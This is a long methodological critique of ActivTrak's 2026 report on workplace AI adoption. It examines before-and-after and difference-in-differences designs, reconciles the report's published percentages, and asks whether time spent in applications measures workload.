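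Gallup's figures come from surveys, so they can include AI on phones and inside office programs. The closest comparison for ActivTrak's customers is employees in remote-capable jobs, which are mostly desk jobs. Kemp reported for Gallup in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 66% of these employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2023. ActivTrak's rates were higher in both years, even though its software probably missed embedded AI. Survey respondents may forget a brief visit to an AI tool or not count it as use, and ActivTrak's customers may differ from American employers in general.

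Each of these rates is correct by its own definition. But 80% is the share of employees who used AI at all, so it doesn't measure how many depend on AI or use it every day.

### About four minutes a day

ActivTrak reported that employees spent 0.8% of their total hours in AI tools in 2025, up from 0.1% in 2023, which is the eightfold increase in the report's introduction. Across all three years, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. Only 3% spent between 7% and 10%, the range ActivTrak called the "sweet spot" for productivity.

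The company did not convert these percentages to minutes, but its other figures allow an estimate. Productive time in 2025 averaged 6 hours 36 minutes a day, which was 95% of total computer time, so the total was about 6 hours 57 minutes a day (own calculations).

| Share of computer time | Approximate time a day |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, the average in 2023 | 25 seconds |
| 0.8%, the average in 2025 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
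| 1%, the ceiling for 57% of AI users | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| 7% to 10%, the "sweet spot" | 29 to 42 minutes |

If the 0.8% average includes the one in five employees who didn't use AI, the average among users is about 1% of the working day, or four minutes. Even so, ChatGPT's website was the fifth most used by total hours in 2025.

For almost anyone who uses email regularly, doubling email time would add far more minutes than the average user spends in AI tools. An employee who started with 30 minutes of email a day would have added 31 minutes at ActivTrak's average rate, or more than seven minutes for every minute in an AI tool. The increase would have been only four minutes for an employee who started with about four minutes of email a day (own calculations). However, ActivTrak has not published how long the people in the before-and-after subset spent in AI tools, so they may have used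 AI much more than the average user.

Recorded minutes could also understate AI's influence. An employee might spend 40 seconds asking ChatGPT to draft a client proposal, then ten minutes editing it in Outlook and another twenty answering the client's questions. The software would record less than a minute of AI and half an hour of email, even though the employee might not have written to the client without AI. Colleagues' use of AI could also increase the time an employee spends reading messages, if they start sending more or longer ones. The recorded minutes probably leave out embedded AI altogether.

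Four minutes of AI use may not limit what AI can do, but that alone doesn't explain why email time doubled. When AI drafts a message that the employee would have written anyway, it should usually reduce the time spent in Outlook. For total email time to double while each message takes less time, people would have to handle more than twice as many messages. That could happen in sales or customer support, but ActivTrak published no message counts. Recorded AI use in the main sample was so low that attributing the whole increase to AI requires evidence of what people did with those few minutes, which ActivTrak's report doesn't contain.

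## What comparing 180 days before with 180 days after can show

A before-and-after comparison shows how much people's recorded time changed. To work out how much of that change came from AI, ActivTrak would also need to know how the same people would have spent the second 180 days without it. If their email time would have risen by 80% anyway, AI caused less than a quarter of the 104% increase. If their email time would have fallen, AI's effect was larger than the whole increase (own calculations).

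### The estimate and the effect

Suppose an employee averages 30 minutes of email a day in the 180 days before adopting AI and 61 minutes in the 180 days after (own example). The estimate and the effect come from different subtractions:

- Before-and-after estimate = average after adoption − average before adoption
- Effect of AI = average after adoption − what that average would have been without AI

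If an employee's email time rises from 30 minutes before adopting AI to 61 minutes after, the estimated effect of AI is 31 minutes. That estimate is correct only if email time would have stayed at 30 minutes without AI. If it would have risen to 50 minutes anyway, AI added 11 minutes and something else caused the other 20.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) call this assumption time invariance in their guide for researchers, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*. In a large group it has to hold only on average, because one person's unrelated increase can offset another's decrease. It also requires that people not change their behaviour in anticipation of adopting AI. If a sales team postponed a big mailing until its AI licences arrived, its email time before adoption would be unusually low and the estimate would be too high.

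An important strength of the comparison is that each person serves as their own baseline. A sales manager may spend two hours a day in email and a programmer 15 minutes, but subtracting each person's earlier average removes that difference. It also removes differences in anything else that stays constant, such as seniority or a preference for writing over phoning. ActivTrak's October 2026 finding that AI users have longer workdays than non-users lacks this protection.

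Methodologists have long considered this protection insufficient. In their 1963 guide, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley introduced the design as a "bad example", although they thought it worth using where nothing better was possible. The problems they list apply closely to office work.

### What else could have changed

A general trend could explain the 5% rise in collaboration time that ActivTrak reported after adoption. In ActivTrak's main sample, collaboration time rose by 34% between 2023 and 2025. At a steady rate, that trend would add about 7% over the 180 days between the midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods (own calculation), so adopters' collaboration time may have grown no faster than everyone else's. The comparison is rough, since the main sample includes adopters and may not have followed the same people throughout.

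A general trend can't explain the email result in the same way. If email time rose 104% every 180 days, it would grow eighteenfold in two years (own calculation), but total productive time in the main sample rose by only 5%.

An outside event can also affect the results, and a longer study leaves more time for one to occur. Campbell and Stanley give the example of a 1940 classroom study of Nazi propaganda. France fell while the students were reading the material, and its defeat probably changed their attitudes more than the propaganda did. ActivTrak's two periods together last almost a year, but its users probably adopted AI at many different times, so an event in any one month would fall before adoption for some people and after it for others.

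Events that lead people to adopt AI are more of a problem, because they happen around the adoption date. Suppose an analyst becomes an account manager and opens ChatGPT in her first week to help with client proposals. Her new job raises her email time from 30 minutes to two hours, but a before-and-after comparison could attribute the increase to AI. Studying more people doesn't remove this error if many of them also started using AI because their work changed.

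But job changes alone probably don't explain a doubling of email time. If AI had no effect and everyone else's email time stayed the same, about 35% of adopters would need an increase as large as the analyst's to raise the average by 104% (own calculation, assuming everyone started with the same email time). Fewer would be enough if ActivTrak averaged each person's percentage change and some people started with almost no email time.

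A temporary busy period can raise or lower the estimate. In the table, an employee normally spends 30 minutes a day in email, a project adds 40 minutes a day for 120 days, and AI has no effect.

| Adoption date | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the project | 30 min | 57 min | +89% |
| Halfway through | 43 min | 43 min | None |
| Day after the project ends | 57 min | 30 min | −47% |

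People may be more likely to try a new tool at the start of a busy period than at the end, in which case the errors would mostly exaggerate the increase (own inference).

Email time may also rise because it was unusually low before adoption. Campbell and Stanley illustrated this effect with invented test scores averaging 10. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test averaged 8.5 on the second, although the group as a whole had not improved. Low scores are partly due to bad luck, which tends not to recur. Similarly, depression often eases with time. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review of treatment studies in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10% to 15% before receiving any treatment.

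In an office, the low period could be a quiet half-year or an employee's first months in a job. If someone was hired 180 days before adopting AI, their entire "before" period was training and settling in. Their email would probably have increased even without AI as they met more colleagues and took on more work.

A move to new chat software or a change in ActivTrak's settings can also raise recorded time without any change in behaviour. If either happens around the adoption date, the increase will look like an effect of AI in the comparison.

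Averages can also change because people leave the data. In a hypothetical group of ten employees, five spend 20 minutes a day in email and five spend 80. If three of the light email users leave after adopting AI, the group's average rises from 50 minutes to 63, a 26% increase, although nobody's habits changed. ActivTrak could avoid this by including only people with complete records, but the study would then exclude anyone who left partway through.

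### Opposite halves of the year

Two adjacent periods of 180 days cover nearly a full year, so they fall in opposite seasons. For someone who adopted AI on 1 July 2024, the "before" period ran from 3 January to 30 June and the "after" period from 1 July to 27 December. The "after" period included the summer and most of the Christmas season. For someone who adopted on 1 January, the "before" period included them instead.

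As an example not taken from the study, suppose employees average 60 minutes of email a day from January to June and 50 minutes from July to December every year. Even if AI has no effect, email time rises by 10 minutes for those who adopt it in January and falls by 10 minutes for those who adopt it in July. If equal numbers adopt in each month, the changes cancel out. If 70% adopt in January and 30% in July, the average rises from 53 minutes to 57, or about 8%.

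Seasonal differences would mostly average out if ActivTrak's users adopted AI evenly through the year, but not if many employers launched AI tools in the same month, for example at the start of a budget year. ActivTrak has not published the distribution of adoption dates. Seasonal variation is probably too small to double email time, but it could easily produce a change the size of the 5% rise in collaboration.

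### Who could be in the subset

The before-and-after subset is far smaller than the main sample, even though most people in the main sample used AI. One possible reason is that ActivTrak required complete records for all 360 days.

If so, and if the adoption date was the first recorded use of AI, the following people could not qualify (own inference):

- people who used AI in the first half of 2023, before they had 180 days of records
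- new recruits who opened an AI tool in their first six months
- people who left, or whose employer stopped using ActivTrak, within 180 days of adopting AI
- people who started using AI after early July 2025

The average person in the main sample probably has about 18 months of records. Someone with that many would qualify only if they adopted AI in roughly the middle six months (own calculation). This could exclude a large share of users, though ActivTrak may have had other requirements too.

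Under these conditions, the subset would mostly consist of people who stayed with one employer for about a year or more and worked for at least six months without recorded AI use. The results might be accurate for them but not apply to a graduate who has used ChatGPT since the first day of work.

Excluding leavers could also hide some of the ways AI reduces work. Imagine that a company gives its support staff an AI tool and, three months later, cuts a third of the jobs because the tool answers routine questions. The laid-off employees wouldn't have 180 days of records after adoption, so the study would exclude them. Their remaining colleagues might take over some of their messages and handle more email. The comparison would then show more email per person, even though AI had reduced the company's total work (own example).

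The number of companies also matters, because the subset's 10,584 people may not provide 10,584 independent observations. The subset averages 28 people per company, compared with 147 in the main sample (own calculation). If an employer introduced AI to its whole staff during a reorganization, the reorganization would affect all of their results. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of recent methods, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) recommended calculating margins of error at the level where adoption happens independently, which here could often be the company.

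### Subtracting the change among non-adopters

The usual remedy is a comparison group of similar non-adopters, whose change provides an estimate of what would have happened to the adopters anyway. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences:

- Estimated effect = (adopters' average after − adopters' average before) − (non-adopters' average after − non-adopters' average before)

In this invented example, a company starts handling customer questions by email instead of phone while some of its employees are taking up AI.

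| Email time per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 30 min | 60 min | +30 min |
| Non-adopters | 28 min | 50 min | +22 min |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | +8 min |

In the adopters' record, email time doubles from 30 minutes to 60. The non-adopters' record suggests that 22 of the 30 extra minutes would have come without AI, bringing the adopters to 52 minutes. The estimated effect of AI is an increase of 8 minutes, or 15% of 52.

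Baker and colleagues give a real example from American health insurance. In 2014, many states extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to more adults. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths among adults under 65 rose by 3.7 per 100,000 in those states, which on its own could suggest that the extra insurance did harm. But deaths rose by 6.3 per 100,000 in states that didn't extend the programme, so the estimated effect was a reduction of 2.6 per 100,000. Those figures give more weight to counties with more people. When the researchers counted every county equally, the rises were 9.3 and 9.1, and the estimated effect was close to zero.

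ActivTrak could pair each adopter with a non-adopter who had a similar job at the same company, assign the adopter's start date to both, and compare them over the same 360 days. This would largely remove the effects of seasons and company-wide changes in software or settings, because both people would experience them.

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without AI, the averages for adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount, which is known as parallel trends. The two groups can start at different levels, so the unit of measurement can matter. In a made-up example, adopters go from 60 minutes of email to 90, while non-adopters go from 30 to 45. Adopters gained 15 more minutes than non-adopters, but both groups rose by 50%, so AI appears to have had no effect when the change is measured in percentages. Roth and colleagues warned that if trends are parallel in one unit,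 they generally aren't parallel in the other. ActivTrak gave its category results only as percentages, so even with a comparison group, readers could not have checked the results in both units.

### The months before adoption

Researchers can check whether the two groups were changing in parallel before adoption, though they can't observe whether the groups would have continued to do so without it. They plot the difference in email time between adopters and non-adopters for each month, relative to the last month before adoption. If the difference stays roughly constant for the six months before adoption and then grows, the case for an effect is stronger. If it was already growing, something else was probably increasing the adopters' email time.

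Such a plot would be useful even without non-adopters. A steady rise beginning months before adoption would point to a trend, while a sudden rise at adoption would point to AI or to something else that happened at the same time, such as a promotion. ActivTrak's software records activity daily, so the company could have produced monthly figures for the subset. It published only one percentage for the whole 180 days.

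Flat lines before adoption don't prove that the comparison is sound. Something that happens on the adoption date, such as the analyst's new job, doesn't show up in the earlier months. Small samples can also hide a difference. In the Medicaid example, none of the earlier differences between the states was statistically distinguishable from zero, but they averaged about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, more than nearly all of the estimated effects in later years.

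Baker and colleagues therefore recommend calculating how much the estimate would change if the assumption were wrong. The largest one-year divergence before the Medicaid expansion was about four deaths per 100,000. If a divergence of that size also occurred in 2014, the estimated reduction of 2.6 could be anything from a reduction of 6.6 to an increase of 1.4. Sampling error widens the range to between a reduction of 11.1 and an increase of 5.1.

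### When people adopt at different times

Measuring AI's effect is also harder when people adopt it on different dates. A common approach is a regression that allows for fixed differences between people and for changes that affect everyone in a given month. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the result is an average of many smaller comparisons, some of which use people who have already adopted AI as the comparison group for people who adopt it later. Roth and colleagues call these "forbidden comparisons" because AI may still be changing the earlier adopters' work.

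Suppose AI adds 5 minutes of email a day in a person's first six months of use and 15 minutes a day after that. Anna adopts it in January and Ben in July. Between the first and second halves of the year, Ben's daily email time rises by 5 minutes and Anna's by 10. Using Anna as Ben's comparison gives an estimated effect of minus 5 minutes a day, although AI increased email time for both (own example).

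Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have never adopted or have not adopted yet. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) reanalysed 1,430 results from 116 economics papers to see how often the choice of method matters. Switching to a newer method reversed the direction of the estimated effect in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons. The share fell to between 2.8% and 3.9% when Hull counted only reversals in which the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount.

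Results were less reassuring in business research, where *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) found reversals in 25.1% of comparisons with one newer method and 18.0% with another. The reversals were concentrated in a few papers, in data that people or firms entered and left during the study, and in studies where everyone eventually adopted. People also join and leave ActivTrak's records, and only about a fifth of employees were non-users in 2025. The published category increases don't appear to come from a difference-in-differences regression, so the problem would arise only if ActivTrak added a comparison group and used the older method.

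### Why non-users may be a poor comparison

Employees who don't use AI may have different jobs from those who do. In its study of 2025 and 2026, ActivTrak found that AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day and non-users 6 hours 17 minutes. A constant 17-minute gap would cancel out in the subtraction. But if AI users are more often in growing teams or on the way to promotion, their email would increase faster than non-users' even without AI, and the method would count the extra growth as an effect of AI.

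Economists studying job training faced a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, Orley Ashenfelter and David Card considered what happens when people enrol because their earnings have fallen below some level. Many of those earnings would have recovered without training, while other people's earnings had not fallen in this way. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that difference-in-differences then overestimates the benefit of the training. The method would also overestimate AI's effect on email if people tended to adopt AI after an unusually quiet period.

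AI can also affect people who don't use it. If adopters send more messages, their colleagues have more to read. Suppose AI adds 20 minutes of email a day for adopters and 5 for the colleagues who receive their messages. Subtracting the colleagues' increase would put the effect on adopters at 15 minutes instead of 20. Comparing adopters with people at other companies would avoid much of this problem, but those people would not go through the same reorganizations and software changes. Some apparent non-users may also be using AI on their phones or inside office programs.

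People who adopt AI later are often a better comparison for early adopters than people who never adopt it, because they are more likely to have similar jobs. Adoption dates were spread over as much as two years, so ActivTrak could have compared 2023 adopters with employees who did not start until 2025. The two groups might still differ in ways that affect their email. Randomized trials avoid this problem by deciding by chance who gets AI.

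Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, applied difference-in-differences to records from Microsoft's office applications at several large international companies. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it, communication actions rose by 7.1%. This figure isn't directly comparable with ActivTrak's because it is based on actions instead of minutes. Selecting people by how much they used AI after adoption may favour those who happened to have more work in those weeks (own inference).

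### The focused-time result

ActivTrak's focused-time result has a comparison group of non-users, whose focused time barely changed. Subtracting their change from the AI users' 9% fall leaves an estimated effect of about 23 fewer minutes a day.

If ActivTrak followed the same users and non-users over the same period, comparing their focus provides better evidence than the email and chat increases. A general decline in focus, a seasonal effect or a new rule in the software would probably have affected non-users too. The comparison still wouldn't rule out a new job or project that led people to use AI and also interrupted them more often.

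If ActivTrak instead compared 2023 with 2025 and sorted people separately in each year, the change could partly come from who counted as an AI user. The share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%, so about a third of the users in 2025 were additional. Users' focused time fell by 23 minutes, or 9%, which implies that it started at about 4 hours 16 minutes. Suppose each person who did not use AI in 2023 averaged 3 hours 8 minutes, and some of them then started using it. The average for users would fall by 23 minutes and the average for non-users would stay the same, even if nobody's working day had changed (own calculation).

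Users and non-users probably didn't differ by more than an hour in focused time, since their productive time differed by only 17 minutes in ActivTrak's later study. If users had 17 minutes more focused time than non-users, new users would account for about 6 of the 23 minutes (own calculation). ActivTrak could settle the question by publishing how it defined the two groups and whether they contained the same people in both years.

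### ActivTrak's own comparison tool

ActivTrak sells a tool called Impact Analysis for comparisons of this kind. A customer defines two "Segments", each a set of teams and a range of dates, and the tool displays their productive time, focused time and application use side by side. In one of ActivTrak's examples, a company compares its engineering team in the three months before and the three months after a change of leadership. ActivTrak has not said publicly whether its researchers used the tool for the March report.

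The tool can also compare a team testing a new program with one that isn't. It shows only two Segments at a time, so a customer who wanted a difference-in-differences estimate would have to run a before-and-after comparison for each team and subtract one result from the other by hand (own inference). Because each Segment has fixed dates, the tool suits a company-wide launch better than a study in which each employee has their own adoption date.

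ActivTrak's customer announcement, *Impact Analysis now included in Insights*, says the tool "helps eliminate the 'what-ifs'". In its more cautious instructions, ActivTrak advises customers to compare periods of equal length, change only one thing at a time and allow for holidays and busy quarter-ends. It also suggests starting the "after" period a little late, since habits can take weeks to settle, and checking whether a difference persists from month to month.

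ActivTrak also warns in the instructions that a difference between two Segments was "not necessarily" caused by the change, because seasonality, staffing changes and project deadlines can affect the results. The March report has no similar warning beside its before-and-after figures.

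## Whether the published percentages fit together

ActivTrak's figures should agree with one another if they describe the same people and use the same method. In the main sample, they do. Between 2023 and 2025, collaboration rose by 13 minutes a day, multitasking rose by 10 and focused time fell by 4, which adds up to the 19-minute rise in productive time that ActivTrak reported. The before-and-after results are much harder to reconcile with each other or with the main sample.

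### Chat up 145%, collaboration up 5%

Since collaboration time is normally chat plus meetings, its growth in minutes has to lie somewhere between the growth of the two:

- Collaboration growth = (chat growth × chat's share of collaboration time before adoption) + (meeting growth × meetings' share)

If meeting time stayed flat, chat made up only about 3.4% of collaboration time before adoption, and if meeting time grew, chat's share was even smaller. The main sample averaged 39 minutes of collaboration a day in 2023, so 3.4% would be about 1 minute 20 seconds of chat, rising to 3 minutes 20 seconds after adoption (own calculations). That is very little for office workers, although the average could be low because many of them never used chat.

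ActivTrak also reported that time in every measured work category rose by at least 27%. If meeting software was one of those categories, both parts of collaboration rose by at least 27%, so collaboration as a whole must have as well. That would make the 5% figure impossible, provided all three figures are changes in the same people's total or average minutes (own calculation).

One promising explanation for the conflict is that the study counted some chat as multitasking. Under the rule described earlier, chat remains collaboration even when someone is switching rapidly, but ActivTrak's glossary gives an example of multitasking in which a project manager switches between email, project software and chat. If the study followed that example, chat could have grown a lot without adding much to collaboration. Employers can also choose which categories count as collaboration, but this is a less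 promising explanation because adding email, which rose 104%, would make the conflict worse.

The 5% may also come from a separate calculation. ActivTrak labelled the subset "Work Categories Before/After AI Adoption" in its list of data sets, but collaboration time is a total of categories. ActivTrak (2026) left the 5% out of its press release but included the increases in email, chat and business management.

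The unit of the 145% figure is also slightly uncertain. The March report gives it as time, but ActivTrak's *ISMG Podcast Interview*, a blog post about an interview with Mauch, describes it as "145% more chat sessions". If it counts sessions, there may be no conflict, because people could open chat more than twice as often without spending much more time there. But the post isn't reliable on figures. It also says burnout risk dropped to 22%, while the report gives a 22% fall, to 5% of employees.

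### An eight-hour productive day

The main sample's average productive time rose from 6 hours 17 minutes a day in 2023 to 6 hours 36 minutes. If every category of productive time had grown by 27%, the smallest increase ActivTrak reported, the total would have reached 7 hours 59 minutes. With the usual 5% of computer time spent on other things, people would have been at their screens for about 8 hours 24 minutes. That would have left 29 minutes of the average 2023 workday for lunch, phone calls and everything else away from the computer (own calculations).

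This tension does not amount to a refutation, because the samples and periods differ. The main sample includes people who never used AI and people who already used it in 2023. The share using AI rose by 27 percentage points. If each of those additional users gained 102 productive minutes a day and nobody else changed, the overall average would rise by about 27 minutes (own calculation), not very far from 19. The expected rise would be larger if many of the 2023 users started late that year, since most of their increase would have come afterwards.

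*Productivity Lab Findings* (Altemus, 2026) reported a 17-minute gap in productive time between AI users and non-users, which is harder to reconcile with a 27% increase. If adopting AI had raised the users' productive time by 27%, they would have averaged about 5 hours 10 minutes before, over an hour less than the non-users (own calculation). People who adopt AI might work less at their computers beforehand, but ActivTrak has published nothing to suggest a gap that large.

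The time types raise a similar problem. If adopters started from the main sample's 2023 averages, gained 102 productive minutes, gained 2 minutes of collaboration and lost 23 minutes of focused time, their multitasking would have to rise from 1 hour 23 minutes a day to almost three and a half hours to make up the difference (own calculation). In the main sample, multitasking rose by 10 minutes. The comparison is loose because the 23-minute fall may not come from the subset.

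Perhaps the "measured" categories cover only a small part of the day. If they grew by 27% or more but added only 19 minutes in total, they could have taken up no more than 70 minutes at the start (own calculation). More than five hours of productive time would then fall outside "every measured work category", and the finding that no category decreased would not apply to most of the working day.

### Focused time among users, non-users and everyone

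AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day and non-users' barely changed, but the average across the main sample fell by only 4 minutes. If a constant 80% of people used AI, the average should have fallen by about 18 minutes. A fall of 4 minutes would mean that only 17% of the sample used AI (own calculations).

The share of AI users rose from 53% to 80%, and the effect of that rise on average focused time depends on how much focused time users and non-users had to begin with. The table assumes that users' average fell by 23 minutes and non-users' stayed the same (own calculations).

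| Users' focused time in 2023, compared with non-users' | Change in the average for everyone |
|---|---|
| 53 minutes more | −4 minutes |
| The same | −18 minutes |
| 27 minutes less | −26 minutes |

A changing mix can therefore reconcile the figures only if AI users started with nearly an hour more focused time than non-users. In ActivTrak's previous annual report, AI users had 27 minutes less than non-users. That is evidence against this explanation, but the gap may have been different in the 2026 study because the samples differed. The earlier sample covered 218,900 employees at 777 companies between 2022 and 2024, according to HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak* (2025), a copy of the press release.

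The figures would fit together better if the focus comparison used a stricter definition of an AI user than the one behind the 80%. If ActivTrak limited the comparison to frequent users, they could plausibly be close to 17% of the sample. Alternatively, the 23-minute fall could come from the before-and-after subset. Those 10,584 people are about 6% of the main sample, so a fall of that size among them would lower the overall average by only a minute and a half (own calculation).

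### Large percentages from small amounts

The 346% increase almost certainly started from a small amount. An employee who spent two hours a day in that category would have ended up at 8 hours 55 minutes, longer than ActivTrak's average workday. An employee who spent 30 seconds a day in it would have added 1 minute 44 seconds (own calculations). A photo caption in Burleigh's article applied the 346% to workers' "daily tasks, from messaging to business management", but messaging rose by 145% and business management by 94%.

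This unnamed category could be AI tools, since they have their own category in ActivTrak's *Benchmark Your Workforce* (2026). But that is possible only if people had used AI a little before their adoption date. If that date was their first recorded use, their earlier time in AI tools would be zero, and a percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated (own inference).

A small starting amount could also explain the 94% rise in business management, because many employees rarely open human resources or accounting software. That explanation is less plausible for email, which most office workers use every day.

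### Averaging each person's percentage

The chat and collaboration percentages could also conflict because they were calculated by averaging individual percentages instead of adding up everyone's minutes. In this invented example, two employees each collaborate for 65 minutes a day before adopting AI.

| Minutes a day | Employee A | Employee B | Average of their percentage changes | Change in their total minutes |
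|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5 → 20 | 60 → 54 | +145% | +14% |
| Meetings | 60 → 53 | 5 → 10 | +44% | −3% |
| Collaboration | 65 → 73 | 65 → 64 | +5% | +5% |

The averaged percentages reproduce ActivTrak's pattern. Chat rises by 145%, collaboration rises by 5%, and chat and meetings each rise by at least 27%. Yet the two employees together spend only nine more minutes in chat and less time in meetings.

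Employee A's chat time rises from 5 minutes to 20, an increase of 300%, and averaging that with Employee B's 10% decrease gives 145%. Collaboration rises much less because each employee's total collaboration time is larger and steadier than the smaller of its two parts. The chat and collaboration figures can therefore both be correct as averages of individual percentages, although they cannot both be changes in total minutes if meetings rose by 27%.

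This method also favours increases. A person's time in a category can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any percentage. If one employee goes from 10 minutes to 20 and another from 20 to 10, their percentage changes are +100% and −50%. The average is +25%, although their combined time has not changed (own example).

Ordinary variation from one half-year to the next could therefore make every category appear to grow, especially those that people use most irregularly. That would explain why ActivTrak found no decreases, and why the categories could all rise by 27% or more without anyone working an eight-hour productive day. Of the arithmetical explanations here, only this one could account for all the category results at once (own inference). ActivTrak has not confirmed that it averaged percentages this way, and an analyst could have limited the problem by excluding people who started with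 very little time in a category.

### Unequal numbers of recorded days

Both periods last 180 calendar days, but a person may have fewer days of records in one than in the other. Someone might have joined the company halfway through the "before" period, taken parental leave or worked on a computer without the agent.

Suppose an employee spends 30 minutes a day on email both before and after adopting AI, and the data cover 90 days before adoption and 180 days after. Total email time rises from 45 hours to 90, a 100% increase, even though daily email time hasn't changed. To reach ActivTrak's 104%, daily email time after adoption would only have to be about 30 minutes 36 seconds.

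ActivTrak's dashboards avoid this problem by showing averages per active day, including for collaboration. If the researchers used a daily average for collaboration but total time for each category, the 5% and the 145% would not be directly comparable. With twice as many recorded days after adoption, a 145% rise in total chat time would mean that average daily chat time rose by about 22%. If daily meeting time stayed flat, chat could then have made up 22% of collaboration time instead of 3.4% (own calculations).

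But recorded days probably did not double across the whole subset. If they had, the category with the 27% increase would have fallen by 36% a day. An increase of 27% in recorded days after adoption would account for all of that category's increase and still leave email up by 61% a day (own calculations). Unequal numbers of recorded days may therefore have inflated the results without causing most of the increase.

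HRTech Cube's copy of the 2025 press release puts AI use at nearly 10 minutes a day, but the 0.8% of computer time in the March 2026 report comes to about 3 minutes 20 seconds a day. AI use is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds while adoption was growing. ActivTrak may have calculated the earlier figure only for AI users, or only for days when they used AI, and the later one for everyone (own inference).

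The percentages are probably not changes in each category's share of the day, although ActivTrak's Impact Analysis tool displays categories that way. Shares add up to 100%, so they cannot all increase unless some categories are missing.

### Which explanations remain possible

Each column in the table covers one explanation by itself. The last column is for the case where people had twice as many recorded days after adoption as before and ActivTrak added up their time (own assessments and calculations).

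| Published increase | Small starting amount | Averaged individual percentages | Twice as many recorded days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 104% | Possible if many people barely used email | Possible | Explains nearly all of it |
| Chat and messaging, 145% | Possible | Possible | Leaves a rise of about 22% a day |
| Business management, 94% | Plausible for occasional users | Possible | Explains more than all of it |
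| Unnamed category, 346% | Very likely | Possible | Leaves a rise of 123% a day |
| Smallest increase, 27% | Possible | Possible | Implies a fall of 36% a day |

The 5% rise in collaboration needs explaining only when compared with the figure for chat. For the 23-minute fall in focused time, it is unclear which people ActivTrak counted as users. ActivTrak has confirmed none of these explanations, and more than one may apply.

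The increases could also be real and large. Perhaps the people in the subset used computers unusually little before adopting AI, or took on much more communication at about the same time. Either would explain why they differ from the main sample, but not how chat could grow so much faster than collaboration.

ActivTrak could settle most of this with a short table for the subset, giving the following for each category:

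- **Average minutes per active day, before and after.** These would show whether the categories add up to a possible working day.
- **The median person's minutes in each period, and the median change.** If average chat time rose by 145% but the median person's hardly moved, a minority of people produced the increase.
- **The number of recorded days in each period.** Similar numbers would rule out unequal records as an explanation.
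- **The spread of individual changes.** The range covering the middle half of the group would show whether the increases came from a few people who started near zero.

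## Whether more time in applications means more work

ActivTrak's conclusion that AI does not reduce workloads depends on three premises:

1. After adopting AI, people spent more time in every category of work application that ActivTrak measured.
2. AI caused the increase.
3. Time in work applications measures workload.

The first premise is uncertain because the published percentages are hard to reconcile, and the second because the category increases have no comparison group. Even if both are true and AI doubled the time people spend in email, the conclusion that they had more work to do would still depend on the third premise, for which ActivTrak gave no argument.

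ActivTrak wrote as if time and output were the same thing. It summed up the main sample's 5% rise in productive hours and slightly shorter workday as "more output in less time", although it had not measured output. For the before-and-after subset, Altemus gave the increases in email and chat, then wrote that high-performing employees were "increasing output".

### A week of insurance claims

Workload is the amount of work a person has to do. It differs from hours (how long they work), output (what they finish), pace (output per hour), effort (how hard they find it) and quality (how good the result is). In a made-up example, an insurance assessor receives 45 claims a week, decides 40 of them in 40 hours at her computer, and gets two wrong. Each row of the table changes one part of her week.

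| What changes | Her new week | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 60 claims arrive, and she still decides 40 | Same |
| Hours | Slow software stretches the same 40 decisions to 44 hours | Up 10% |
| Pace and output | AI summaries help her decide 50 claims in 40 hours | Same |
| Effort | All 40 claims involve angry disputes | Same |
| Quality | She gets six decisions wrong | Same |

Her recorded time rises only in the week when the software is slow, even though she has no more claims than before. It doesn't change when 15 extra claims arrive and her backlog grows.

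Time spent in an application is a reasonable substitute for the amount of work done only if people keep working at the same pace, and people use AI largely to change their pace. If AI let them handle emails 1.5 times as fast, the 104% increase in email time that ActivTrak found would mean about three times as many emails. If each email took twice as long, perhaps because colleagues had started sending long AI-written messages, the same increase would mean only 2% more emails (own calculations).

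ActivTrak could reasonably define workload as anything that takes up an employee's day, so that an extra hour of email counts as work even if it achieves nothing. Workload would then depend on the total time across all activities. An employee who spends 30 more minutes on email and 40 fewer on the phone would have less work. ActivTrak published no total for the subset, and its software would not have detected the phone calls.

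The definition also affects ActivTrak's statement that there is no evidence of AI freeing capacity. The report's glossary defines capacity as productive hours worked as a percentage of those expected. If AI helps an employee write a report in half the time and she uses the time saved to write another, her capacity figure stays the same although she has written twice as much.

### What the record leaves out

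Some of the clearest accounts of unrecorded work come from *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022) that drew on interviews and hundreds of written submissions from employees. One employee, Carol Kraemer, was a finance executive paid $200 an hour at ESW Capital, a group of software companies. A program called WorkSmart photographed her and her screen at an unpredictable moment in every ten minutes, and the company paid only for time the system counted as active.

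Kraemer said the software missed sums she did on paper, printouts she read and time she spent thinking. She also oversaw more than a dozen people, and mentoring them often left no digital trace. Employees could ask to be paid for offline work, but Kraemer said she needed 55 or 60 hours in front of the computer to get 40 counted. At that rate, WorkSmart left out between 27% and 33% of her computer time (own calculation).

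A former supervisor at UnitedHealth Group said that laptops marked social workers as idle while they counselled patients in drug treatment centres. The time they spent active on their laptops affected their performance ratings and pay. The company replied that it considers several factors and that no single measure can fully assess performance.

People who write to a newspaper about monitoring are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, and ActivTrak's software is less intrusive than WorkSmart. But ActivTrak's agent can't detect thinking, work on paper or a conversation with a patient either.

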